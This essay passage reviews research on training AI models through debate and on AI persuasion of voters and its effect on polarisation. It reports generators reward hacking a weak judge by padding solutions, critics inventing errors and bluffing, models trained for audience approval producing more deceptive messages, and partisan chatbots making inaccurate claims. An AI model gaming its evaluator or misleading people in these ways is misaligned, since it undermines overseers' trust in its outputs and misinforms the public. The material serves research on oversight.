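| A case for each answer, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| A case for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate came from the judge hearing a case for both answers, from consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments. One-round debates, in which nobody could reply, were as useful to the judge as two-round debates. Refutation is central to the theory of debate, but it contributed little here. The debaters may have been too weak to refute each other well, or the judge may have ignored their refutations.

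### A generator and a critic

The most informative experiment so far is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026). RLAIF means reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task better. A generator solves a competition maths problem and shows its solution. A critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the generator, it gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

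One model, similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played the generator and the critic and learned from both roles. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It did not learn during training, so the generator and critic could keep adapting to its weaknesses without it adapting in return. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the generator soon overtook it. This setup imitates a future in which developers use an older AI system to help train a stronger one.

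For comparison, the researchers trained a generator without a critic. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to fill its solutions with text that was irrelevant to the mathematics and served only to sway the judge. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the judge accepts every correct solution and rejects every wrong one, and 0 if its verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 5 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is then about 0.76. If the generator becomes more convincing without becoming more accurate, the judge might accept 69 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones. The generator's reward would rise from 70% to 93%, while the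 coefficient would fall to about 0.33.

This coefficient fell steadily during training without a critic. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy levelled off instead of dropping.

| Source of the reward | Generator's peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers. The two-point gain is small, and the researchers say that their statistics overstate its certainty. The stability is more useful, because someone without an answer key can't tell from the rising reward when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

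These percentages measure how often the generator solves the problem, not how accurate the judge is. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post with the same title as the paper that, after training, developers would keep only the generator's first response and discard the critic. They compare the critic to "a highly motivated defense attorney" and accept that it may lie, as long as the generator learns to give correct answers. The experiment therefore supports debate as a way to train a problem-solver, but it doesn't show that the trained critic would be a good adviser to someone deciding what to believe.

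### Rewards override instructions

In most runs, the critic was told to act as an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and objecting only to errors that mattered. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because it received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was correct. Critics told to make the strongest case against the solution ended up behaving the same way. They pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of the problem.

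Rewards can also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, it did so at first, but training soon taught it to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. Its peak accuracy was about the same as usual. This is encouraging, but a model that openly follows an instruction to fail is much easier to correct than one with a hidden aim of its own.

A critic told to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing errors despite training, and the judge still believed it, although the generator's accuracy improved. Training stopped critics from following the instruction to mislead only where doing so lost them the contest.

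In a further experiment, the critic was rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever way that was, but it improved slowly. The same model could learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, so the difficulty was in convincing the judge. Perhaps the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or the judge rarely changed its first verdict.

### The critic that talked too much

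These results depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the judge tended to favour whichever side wrote more, so the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. A likely reason is that once the critic wins nearly every time, the generator's reward hardly depends on whether its answer is right.

The researchers then limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised it for going over, though it could still reason privately at any length. Training was stable under all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues now think hacking the judge is "the default outcome" of debate training unless something restrains the players.

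A 150-word limit may protect the judge from empty objections, but it may also keep out some of the best ones, because a critic may need more words to explain a subtle error to a judge who can't find it alone. Debate training took longer than training the generator alone, partly because only half of each batch of training examples improved the solutions.

Letting the generator reply to the critic may help in a different way. The researchers made the judge much weaker by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff, sometimes claiming the generator had made statements it never made. When the generator could answer these objections, the judge's verdicts were more reliable, and the generator's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy with the normal judge and no reply. The generator's replies were full of emphasis and accusations,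 so the tone of the debate did not improve, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Adding the reply made no difference with the normal judge.

### Better answers from worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a generator and a critic on maths problems with a weaker judge. The generator's answers also improved in that experiment, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse.

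A debate can mislead the judge and still push the generator towards correct solutions. Suppose the critic is so effective that the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 4% of wrong ones. The judge wrongly rejects nine in ten correct solutions, but a correct solution is still two and a half times as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward, so training favours correct solutions. A developer who wants a better problem-solver might accept this, but the same debate would do more harm than good for a person who has to act on the verdict.

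The experiments differ in too many ways to tell why the judge remained reliable in one and not in the other. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could mostly solve from the start, and then restricted its private reasoning to leave room for improvement. The models, judges and rules also differed.

Training runs are expensive, so it is hard to test one rule at a time. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), researchers at Arcadia Alignment tried a cheaper substitute. They had a model write many solutions to a problem and selected the ones the judge preferred. This imitates training because selection also favors solutions that exploit the judge's weaknesses. If each attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of fooling the judge, at least one of 20 attempts will fool it 64% of the time.

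One study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both generator and critic, with weaker open models as judges. For each problem, Claude wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone made them less accurate, and adding a critic reversed this. A critic also reduced the problem on formal mathematical proofs. Letting the generator reply to the critic improved results further on programming and visual puzzles but worsened them on the proofs, where extra thinking time for the generator helped more than debate.

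Selecting the most effective critiques gave no measurable improvement over using an ordinary critic. This seems to conflict with the preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic that didn't learn worked no better than having no critic. The amount of optimisation pressure on the generator may explain the difference. Choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions applies little pressure, whereas a generator in a long training run has time to learn what a fixed critic misses. However, Arcadia Alignment used only 28 problems for its main results and says it could have missed a small benefit from better critiques.

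### Competing for an audience

Companies and campaigns already compete for approval without anyone assigned to criticize their messages. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this competition in three markets. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, 20 simulated people each compared two messages and chose one. Training then reinforced the message that most of them preferred. In the version shown below, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

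A separate AI model checked the messages and flagged sales pitches that seemed deceptive, and campaign statements or posts that contained figures that were not in the source material.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
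| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Approval rose in every case, though barely for Qwen's sales pitches. The share of flagged messages rose in five cases out of six, even though the models were told to stay faithful to the source. Populist language in the campaign statements also increased, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

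The abstract makes the trade-off sound more dramatic by reporting 188.6% more disinformation on social media for a 7.5% gain in engagement. The 188.6% is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, while Llama's posts became more accurate. For elections, the abstract pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's increase in disinformation. The test for disinformation is also crude. It would flag a correct statistic that the model recalled from training but miss a false claim without a number.

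The false claims probably added little to the pitches' persuasiveness. Llama's sales pitches after training beat its earlier ones by a clear margin, but the share that the checker flagged rose by only 0.3 percentage points, far too little to explain the result. Most of the gain must have come from changes in style or emphasis, with the deception as a side effect. Inaccuracy also seemed to be a by-product when researchers trained models to persuade people about politics.

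### Can a simulated audience stand in for people?

El and Zou checked one result with human participants by asking 38 people to compare product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training. People chose the trained version 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%, very close to its 55.9% in the simulation. At least for product descriptions, the simulated buyers predicted well which text people would prefer on average.

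The check covered only sales, however. People were asked which description would make them more likely to buy, but not whether they had noticed false claims or would have minded them. El and Zou acknowledge that real voters and social media users know things that aren't in the message and can punish a fabrication. The simulated audience had only a short character sketch to go on.

The results also changed with the audience. In a second version, the researchers described each simulated person only by age, sex, education level, income and type of area. Training still raised approval and made populist language and deceptive sales pitches more common, but on average, disinformation in the campaign statements did not increase. If the effect depends on how the researchers describe imaginary voters, we can't assume it would have the same size, or even direction, with real ones.

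Simulations are probably worse substitutes for people who have to find the truth than for people who only state a preference. Carro and colleagues found that debates that improved people's answers made several AI judges less accurate. The debate-training experiments all used AI judges, so this concern also applies to their encouraging results.

### A rival who answers the claim

Competition alone does not explain why some of these experiments went well. Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarding whichever it preferred, hoping that a correct solution would expose a wrong one. Instead, the generator learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In El and Zou's markets, the audience similarly compared two messages, but neither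 writer could point out what was false in the other's.

A critic, by contrast, responds to the generator's claim before the judge rules, and gains if the claim fails. A trick that would have worked on the judge alone now has to work even after the critic has objected. Arnesen and colleagues' results complicate this explanation, because two cases shown side by side were almost as useful as a debate, even though neither answered the other. But those cases always supported opposite answers and quoted from the same story. Two solutions by the same model may contain the same mistake, which comparing them would not reveal. Having advocates take opposite sides on the same claim may therefore matter more than letting them reply to each other, at least when the judge can rely on the evidence.

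Even a direct opponent can exploit the judge, as the critic did before it had a word limit. Hackenburg and colleagues found a related effect with human listeners. Their AI persuader lost its lead over expert debaters once it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. In both cases, volume gave one side an advantage that had little to do with being right. A researcher running a debate can impose a limit on both sides, but a company that trains a chatbot on its users' approval has no reason to accept one unless its competitors do too. Those users also rate the chatbot without first hearing from a critic.

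## Does competition between AI advocates polarise the public?

Someone who uses only one chatbot may never hear from the chatbot that their political opponents use. If millions of people each use only one, skilled AI advocates could push the public's political views further apart.

Political scientists distinguish issue polarisation, the gap in opinion between groups, from affective polarisation, the dislike between political groups. Either can change without the other, so two parties might come to agree about immigration and still despise each other. Neither measures whether a group's opinions are correct. For example, two groups that share a false belief have no issue polarisation on that question.

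Suppose two groups of equal size rate a policy from 0 to 100, with one group averaging 30 and the other 70. One AI advocate argues for the policy and another against it, and each moves its listeners by 10 points.

| What each group hears | Group that began at 30 | Group that began at 70 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the advocate it agrees with | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Only the advocate it disagrees with | 40 | 60 | 20 |
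| Both advocates | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Both, but the advocate in favour moves people by 15 | 35 | 75 | 40 |

Whether competition between AI advocates widens or narrows the gap in public opinion depends on who listens to whom. If everyone hears both advocates and one is stronger, the whole public shifts towards the stronger one's position and the gap stays the same.

The table is based on the assumptions that an advocate shifts the views of its supporters and its opponents by the same amount, and that the effects of two advocates add up. The first assumption is wrong, at least in elections.

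### Rival chatbots in three elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, built pairs of chatbots that argued for rival candidates and randomly assigned each voter to one chatbot. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans placed themselves on a scale from 0 (for Kamala Harris) to 100 (for Donald Trump), then chatted with their assigned chatbot for about six minutes. Similar experiments in 2025 used the main candidates in the Canadian and Polish elections. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

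After the conversations, the audiences of the two rival chatbots differed by 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland, adjusted for people's starting positions. These figures are distances between two audiences that the chatbots pulled in opposite directions, so in Canada and Poland a single chatbot moved its listeners by about five points on average, not the ten points reported in Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

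Most of the movement came from people who talked to the opposing candidate's chatbot. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved a little over 2 points towards him. People who talked to their own candidate's chatbot became only slightly more committed, according to the journal's press release (Nature Asia, 2025, *Artificial intelligence*), partly because a supporter who starts at 98 has almost no room to move up the scale.

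Talking to their own side's chatbot made Americans more likely to say they would vote. Trump supporters rated their chance of voting 2.2 points higher after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot than after talking to the pro-Harris one, and Harris supporters showed almost the same difference in favour of the pro-Harris chatbot. The effect was 4 to 5 points among people who had not already said they were certain to vote. A campaign could therefore gain from talking to its own supporters without widening the gap in opinion. In Canada, however, there was no clear overall effect on turnout intentions, and in Poland only one candidate's supporters showed an effect.

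A smaller experiment, on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, was closer to the situation in the table. After talking to a chatbot, strong opponents of the proposal were 14.8 points more supportive than a control group, while strong supporters were 5.6 points less supportive. Together, these shifts would narrow the gap between the two camps by about 20 points.

The same experiment also randomly assigned people with moderate views to a chatbot that argued for one side or the other, and the two groups ended up 22.7 points apart. Rival advocates can therefore divide people who started out with similar views, even when nobody chooses a chatbot for political reasons. On a new issue, where few people have a firm view, this may matter more than the effect on committed partisans.

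When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the difference between the rival audiences fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Withholding information about each Polish voter from the chatbots had no clear effect. Both results fit the earlier evidence that AI persuades mainly by supplying information about the topic.

### One side's chatbot was less accurate

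In all three countries, the chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than rival chatbots, though the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts. Another AI model scored the accuracy of the American messages from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. The researchers estimated that the pro-Trump chatbot's opening messages scored about 35 points lower than the pro-Harris chatbot's, and that the difference shrank to about 9 points by the fourth message. Twelve other language models showed a similar difference when writing opening messages for the same kind of conversation.

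If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, voters who listen to their own side will differ in the accuracy of their information as well as in their opinions. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the chatbots reflect imbalances in what the models "know".

The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. Some of the scores that Lin and colleagues published seem to reflect one-sidedness as well as falsehood. A passage that praised Harris's openness got 0 partly for being "subjective and heavily biased", and a passage about Trump's economic record lost marks for ignoring growth that had begun under his predecessor. An advocate is supposed to be one-sided, so such scores reflect more than how many of its statements are false.

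The researchers also showed 80 statements, with the AI checker's verdicts, to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. On average, the group agreed with every verdict. This makes simple political bias a less likely explanation. However, the group was judging verdicts the checker had already written, and people may grow more confident in a conclusion once they have seen it, as Recchia and colleagues found with AI answers.

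### Chatbots that argue against the listener

The prediction in the second row of the table is that people will move closer together if they hear the side they disagree with. Fisher, Feng and colleagues reported an early test, using chatbots with a hidden slant, in the 2024 preprint *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They asked about 300 Democrats and Republicans to imagine they were mayors dividing spare money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Democrats who consulted a conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted a liberal one raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

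About two-thirds of the people with a slanted chatbot noticed the slant. They seemed as easily swayed as those who didn't, though the study was small enough that it could have missed a moderate difference. If noticing bias offers no protection, labelling chatbots by their politics would help people choose between them but wouldn't make the one they chose less persuasive.

Later experiments tried to reduce polarisation. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, asked 811 Americans how much their country should support Ukraine, on a seven-point scale. The experiment excluded anyone who chose the middle answer, which was to keep support at its current level. A chatbot then spent up to six minutes trying to move each person in the treatment group towards that answer. The gap between liberals and conservatives in this group shrank by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58,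 but did not change in a control group that discussed Ukraine with a different chatbot. About a month later, 70% of the participants answered the question again in a survey disguised as an unrelated study, and the effect was still detectable.

Affective polarisation hardly changed. People felt they understood their opponents better, but they did not like them more or see their moral values as closer to their own. In a second experiment, on immigration, participants who talked to the chatbot did see their opponents' values as more similar to theirs, but they were no more generous when they could share a dollar with someone from the other side.

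The second experiment also compared the chatbot with paid human persuaders and with a page of text containing the same arguments. Walter found no significant difference in how much the three reduced issue polarisation, though the text had the largest effect numerically. A conversation may therefore be unnecessary if people are willing to read the arguments.

Walter's chatbot acted more as a mediator than as a rival advocate, because it argued for the midpoint rather than the other side. Moving people to the midpoint reduces polarisation by definition, but makes them more accurate only if the midpoint is right.

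Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used chatbots that argued against each person's most extreme political view. Their two experiments had 1,035 American participants and covered topics such as gun regulation. One chatbot was firm and direct. Another made the same kind of case but acknowledged the person's view and asked questions about it. A control chatbot discussed a non-political topic.

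Both kinds of opposing chatbot reduced issue polarisation, but their effect on affective polarisation depended on their manners. After talking to the chatbot that listened, people felt warmer towards human opponents and were more willing to talk to them in future. The researchers compared answers from before and after a single chat, so these results don't show how long the changes last.

It may also matter who makes the arguments. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had some people defend their own view against an AI and others play devil's advocate while the AI defended the view they really held. Immediately afterwards, people who had defended their own view had moved further towards the other side than the devil's advocates had, and their feelings about the two parties' supporters had also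 become less one-sided. Both differences were about a fifth of a standard deviation. Classroom research had suggested that devil's advocacy would work better. Defending their own view probably worked better here because people heard opposing arguments from a skilled advocate, while the devil's advocates had to invent their own.

People who defended their own view did equally well whether the AI treated the exchange as a debate to win or as a shared discussion, but those who played devil's advocate did better with the shared discussion. Zhu and colleagues also asked 58 people to write an essay instead of talking to an AI. With the AI formats combined, talking to the AI was no better than writing the essay at reducing dislike, so the researchers warn against treating AI dialogue as a cure for polarisation.

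### Liking the other side without agreeing with it

A chatbot can also change how people feel about a political group without changing their views. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) gave 1,983 Americans a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them about an issue they had chosen. The baseline was a conversation with a chatbot that posed as a member of the person's own party and agreed with them, which is probably the most common kind of political conversation.

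Chatbots reduced affective polarisation most when they took positions that were surprising for their party. A chatbot from the other party who agreed with the person reduced it by 5.3 points on average, mostly by making people warmer towards that party. A chatbot from the person's own party who disagreed with them reduced it by 3.1 points, but mainly by making people cooler towards their own side rather than warmer towards the other.

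People also came to see the two parties as closer together on the issue. This perceived distance, which Kim and colleagues call perceived issue polarisation, fell by 9.6 points after people talked to an agreeable opponent and by 4.6 after they talked to a disagreeing ally. Participants' own opinions did not change detectably.

The comparison was with an agreeable chatbot from the person's own party, so some of these differences might reflect that chatbot making people more partisan. When 1,627 participants answered again at least four weeks later, the only remaining effect on polarisation was that people who had met a disagreeing ally still thought their own party was further from their view.

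The chatbot that acted as an ordinary rival advocate, an opponent who disagrees, also seemed at first to reduce dislike, by 3.0 points. But the effect disappeared when Kim and colleagues looked only at people who had correctly understood which side the chatbot was on. The researchers had also told the chatbot to stay civil. Rival advocates built to win votes might be much ruder, and no experiment here tested the effect of that rudeness.

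### Who would choose to hear the other side?

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers decided which chatbot people talked to. Vargiu and Nai point out that people outside a laboratory can avoid sources they don't like.

We can estimate how one-sided people's choices would have to be for the gap to grow. Suppose a share s of each group hears only its own side's advocate, and everyone else hears only the other side's. If an advocate moves supporters by w points and opponents by o points, then

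change in gap = 2 × [s·w − (1 − s)·o].

The gap between the two sides grows only if s, the share of conversations people have with an advocate they already agree with, is greater than o ÷ (o + w). Here o is how far advocates move opponents, and w is how far they move supporters. When advocates move everyone equally, the threshold is 50%. If they move opponents by 3 points and supporters by 1, which is close to the American election results, the threshold is 75%.

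If people chose advocates as they chose fact-checking chatbots in the study by He and colleagues, about 89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives would hear their own side. If the opposing side's advocate again moved people 3 points and their own side's moved them 1 point, liberals would move left by about 0.6 points and conservatives by about 0.4, so the gap between them would hardly change. Conservatives would move left because more than a third of them would hear the liberal advocate, which would have more room to persuade them.

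The calculation is only an illustration, but it shows that a preference for one's own side doesn't guarantee polarisation. The preference has to outweigh an advocate's greater effect on opponents. That could easily happen on issues where supporters still have plenty of room to become more extreme, or where people hear their own side repeatedly.

People's choices of chatbot may be more one-sided outside experiments, and some evidence suggests they follow party lines. He et al. cite early research on the social media platform X, where users can ask chatbots to check a post. Republicans tended to choose Grok, which its developer has set up to be "not woke", over the more neutral Perplexity. He et al. also found that their own fact-checkers changed people's trust in headlines even when the verdict was wrong, so people who choose a chatbot for its politics may also come to believe its mistakes.

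Walter told the control group's chatbot to make people "feel validated in their opinions" and leave more confident in them, but the gap between liberals and conservatives did not grow. This is a small piece of evidence against the idea that chatbots make users more extreme by flattering them. The result comes from one short conversation with people who already held firm opinions, so we can't infer much from it about someone who hears such flattery every day.

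Flattery may matter more through its effect on which chatbot people return to. Walter's participants enjoyed and trusted the validating chatbot more than the one that challenged them, and Kim and colleagues' participants were less satisfied with conversations that defied their expectations. In an open market, the chatbots that reduced polarisation would therefore lose users to more agreeable ones unless they were also enjoyable to talk to. Hruschka and Appel's result is more encouraging, because their attentive chatbot disagreed with people and still made them more willing to talk to it again.

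Campaigns can contact voters without waiting for them to choose an AI advocate. Hackenburg and colleagues note that American campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and that some reportedly now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. The effect on polarisation would depend on whom they contact. Campaigns trying to win over opponents would contact people who disagree with them, which tends to narrow the gap, while those trying to raise turnout would contact people who already agree. There is little public evidence on how rival campaigns divided their efforts in the 2026 US midterm elections, or on whether the conversations changed anyone's mind.

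### When people hear both sides

The third row of the table is based on the assumption that two equally strong advocates cancel out. The best-known evidence for this comes from experiments with human-written messages, published in 2007 by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman. They showed people competing frames, which are messages that stress different considerations. For instance, one frame might stress free speech and another public safety when the issue is whether to allow a hate group to hold a rally. A strong frame heard alone could move people a long way. When people heard strong frames from both sides, the effects largely cancelled out, and people tended to settle on the view that fitted their own values. A frame's strength mattered more than how often people heard it.

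This suggests that an AI advocate couldn't win just by repeating itself. But it might win by making many different claims, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicts persuasion.

Polarisation can also depend on when people hear each side. In later experiments, Chong and Druckman separated the competing messages by days or weeks, and many people gave more weight to the one they had heard most recently. Suppose that everyone in the table hears both advocates, but each group hears its own side last, after half the effect of the other side's message has faded. Each group then moves 5 points towards its own side, and the gap between them grows from 40 to 50. Equal exposure to both sides is therefore not quite enough to prevent polarisation. A debate avoids this problem by presenting both cases together, and in the COVID-19 debates, judges with opposed general beliefs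 improved by about the same amount.

No study appears to have exposed people to rival AI advocates for weeks or months and let them choose which to hear. The eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues tested a single hidden persuader, which had little effect. Without an experiment on rivals, we can't say whether the effects of many small conversations would add up, fade or cancel out.

### Leaders who choose how divided the public is

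So far, polarisation has been a side effect of advocates trying to win. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) asks what level of polarisation political leaders would want if AI made public opinion cheap to change.

Kunievsky uses "polarisation" in a third sense. The public is most polarised when it splits 50–50 on a policy and least polarised when everyone agrees. If we read the numbers in the table at the start of this section as the percentage of each group that supports the policy, the public splits 50–50 in each of the first three rows. Kunievsky's measure would therefore be the same in all three, though the gap between the groups ranges from 20 to 60 points.

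In the model, a leader needs the support of half the public to carry out a policy. Circumstances change, so the leader may want policy A this year and policy B the next. Changing opinion takes resources, and large changes take disproportionately more than small ones.

Suppose that moving support by x percentage points costs x² ÷ 100, and getting the preferred policy is worth 4. The leader would pay to move opinion by up to 20 points. 60% of people support A, and the leader wants A this year but is equally likely to want either policy next year. If the leader does nothing now, there is an even chance of having to pay 1 next year to lower support for A to 50%, an expected cost of 0.5. Lowering support to 57% now costs 0.09 and cuts the expected future cost to about 0.25, for a total of about 0.34.

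The leader therefore pays to weaken support for a policy they currently want. An evenly split public works like insurance, because a small push in either direction creates a majority. Kunievsky proves that a single leader in this position never moves opinion away from an even split, and produces one faster when persuasion is cheaper.

The calculation changes if a second leader, who always wants the opposite policy, takes over next year. If support for A stays at 60%, this rival can overturn it at a cost of 1. If the first leader raises support to 70%, overturning it would cost the rival 4, which is all the policy is worth. Raising support costs the first leader 1 and brings an expected gain of 2, because there is an even chance that the first leader will still want A next year. The first leader therefore prefers to build a consensus that the rival won't find worth breaking, which Kunievsky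 calls a "semi-lock".

Cheaper persuasion at first strengthens this consensus and then destroys it.

| Cost of persuasion | Support needed to deter the rival | Cost of getting there from 60% | Worth it for a gain of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 1.00 | Yes |
| Half | 78% | 1.67 | Yes |
| A quarter | 90% | 2.25 | No |
| A tenth | Impossible | – | No |

In the last row, the rival could afford to overturn even unanimous support. Kunievsky's simulations of a long rivalry fit this pattern. Leaders often kept the public fairly united when persuasion was expensive, but when it was cheap, neither could block the other and opinion moved to an even split.

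The model is useful because it shows that rivalry between persuaders can unite a public as well as divide it, but it has serious weaknesses as a forecast. In the model, only the leader in power can persuade, so people never hear both sides at once. It also assumes that opinion stays where a leader leaves it, whereas most of the effect Hackenburg and colleagues measured had faded when they checked months later. If opinion drifts back that quickly, neither an even split nor a consensus will hold without constant spending. A leader would also need to reach most of the public, and reaching people with AI has so far been harder than persuading those who listen.

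### Who supplies the advocates

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that even if both sides had the same AI, the companies that build and control the systems would still have a great deal of power, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Two campaigns could pay the same price for the same model and get advocates of very different quality.

Developers already make such decisions. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote conspiracy theories, and few people would object to that. But a company could use the same kind of training to weaken the case for a tax on AI or for a candidate who wants to regulate it. The difference could also arise by accident, as it seems to have with the chatbots for right-leaning candidates, which were less accurate.

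A campaign that one company turns away can go to another, or use a model that anyone can download, so suppliers don't have complete control. But these alternatives protect a campaign only if they are about as persuasive as the best models, and if the leading companies don't all refuse the same positions. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that cheap, skilled advocacy could help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer opponents.

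Polarisation figures would be a poor way to detect a supplier's influence. If both sides' advocates reach everyone but one side's are weaker, the whole public moves towards the stronger side's position and the gap between groups stays the same, as in the last row of the first table. An outside tester would have to ask a model to argue both sides of the same question and compare how willingly, accurately and persuasively it argues each.
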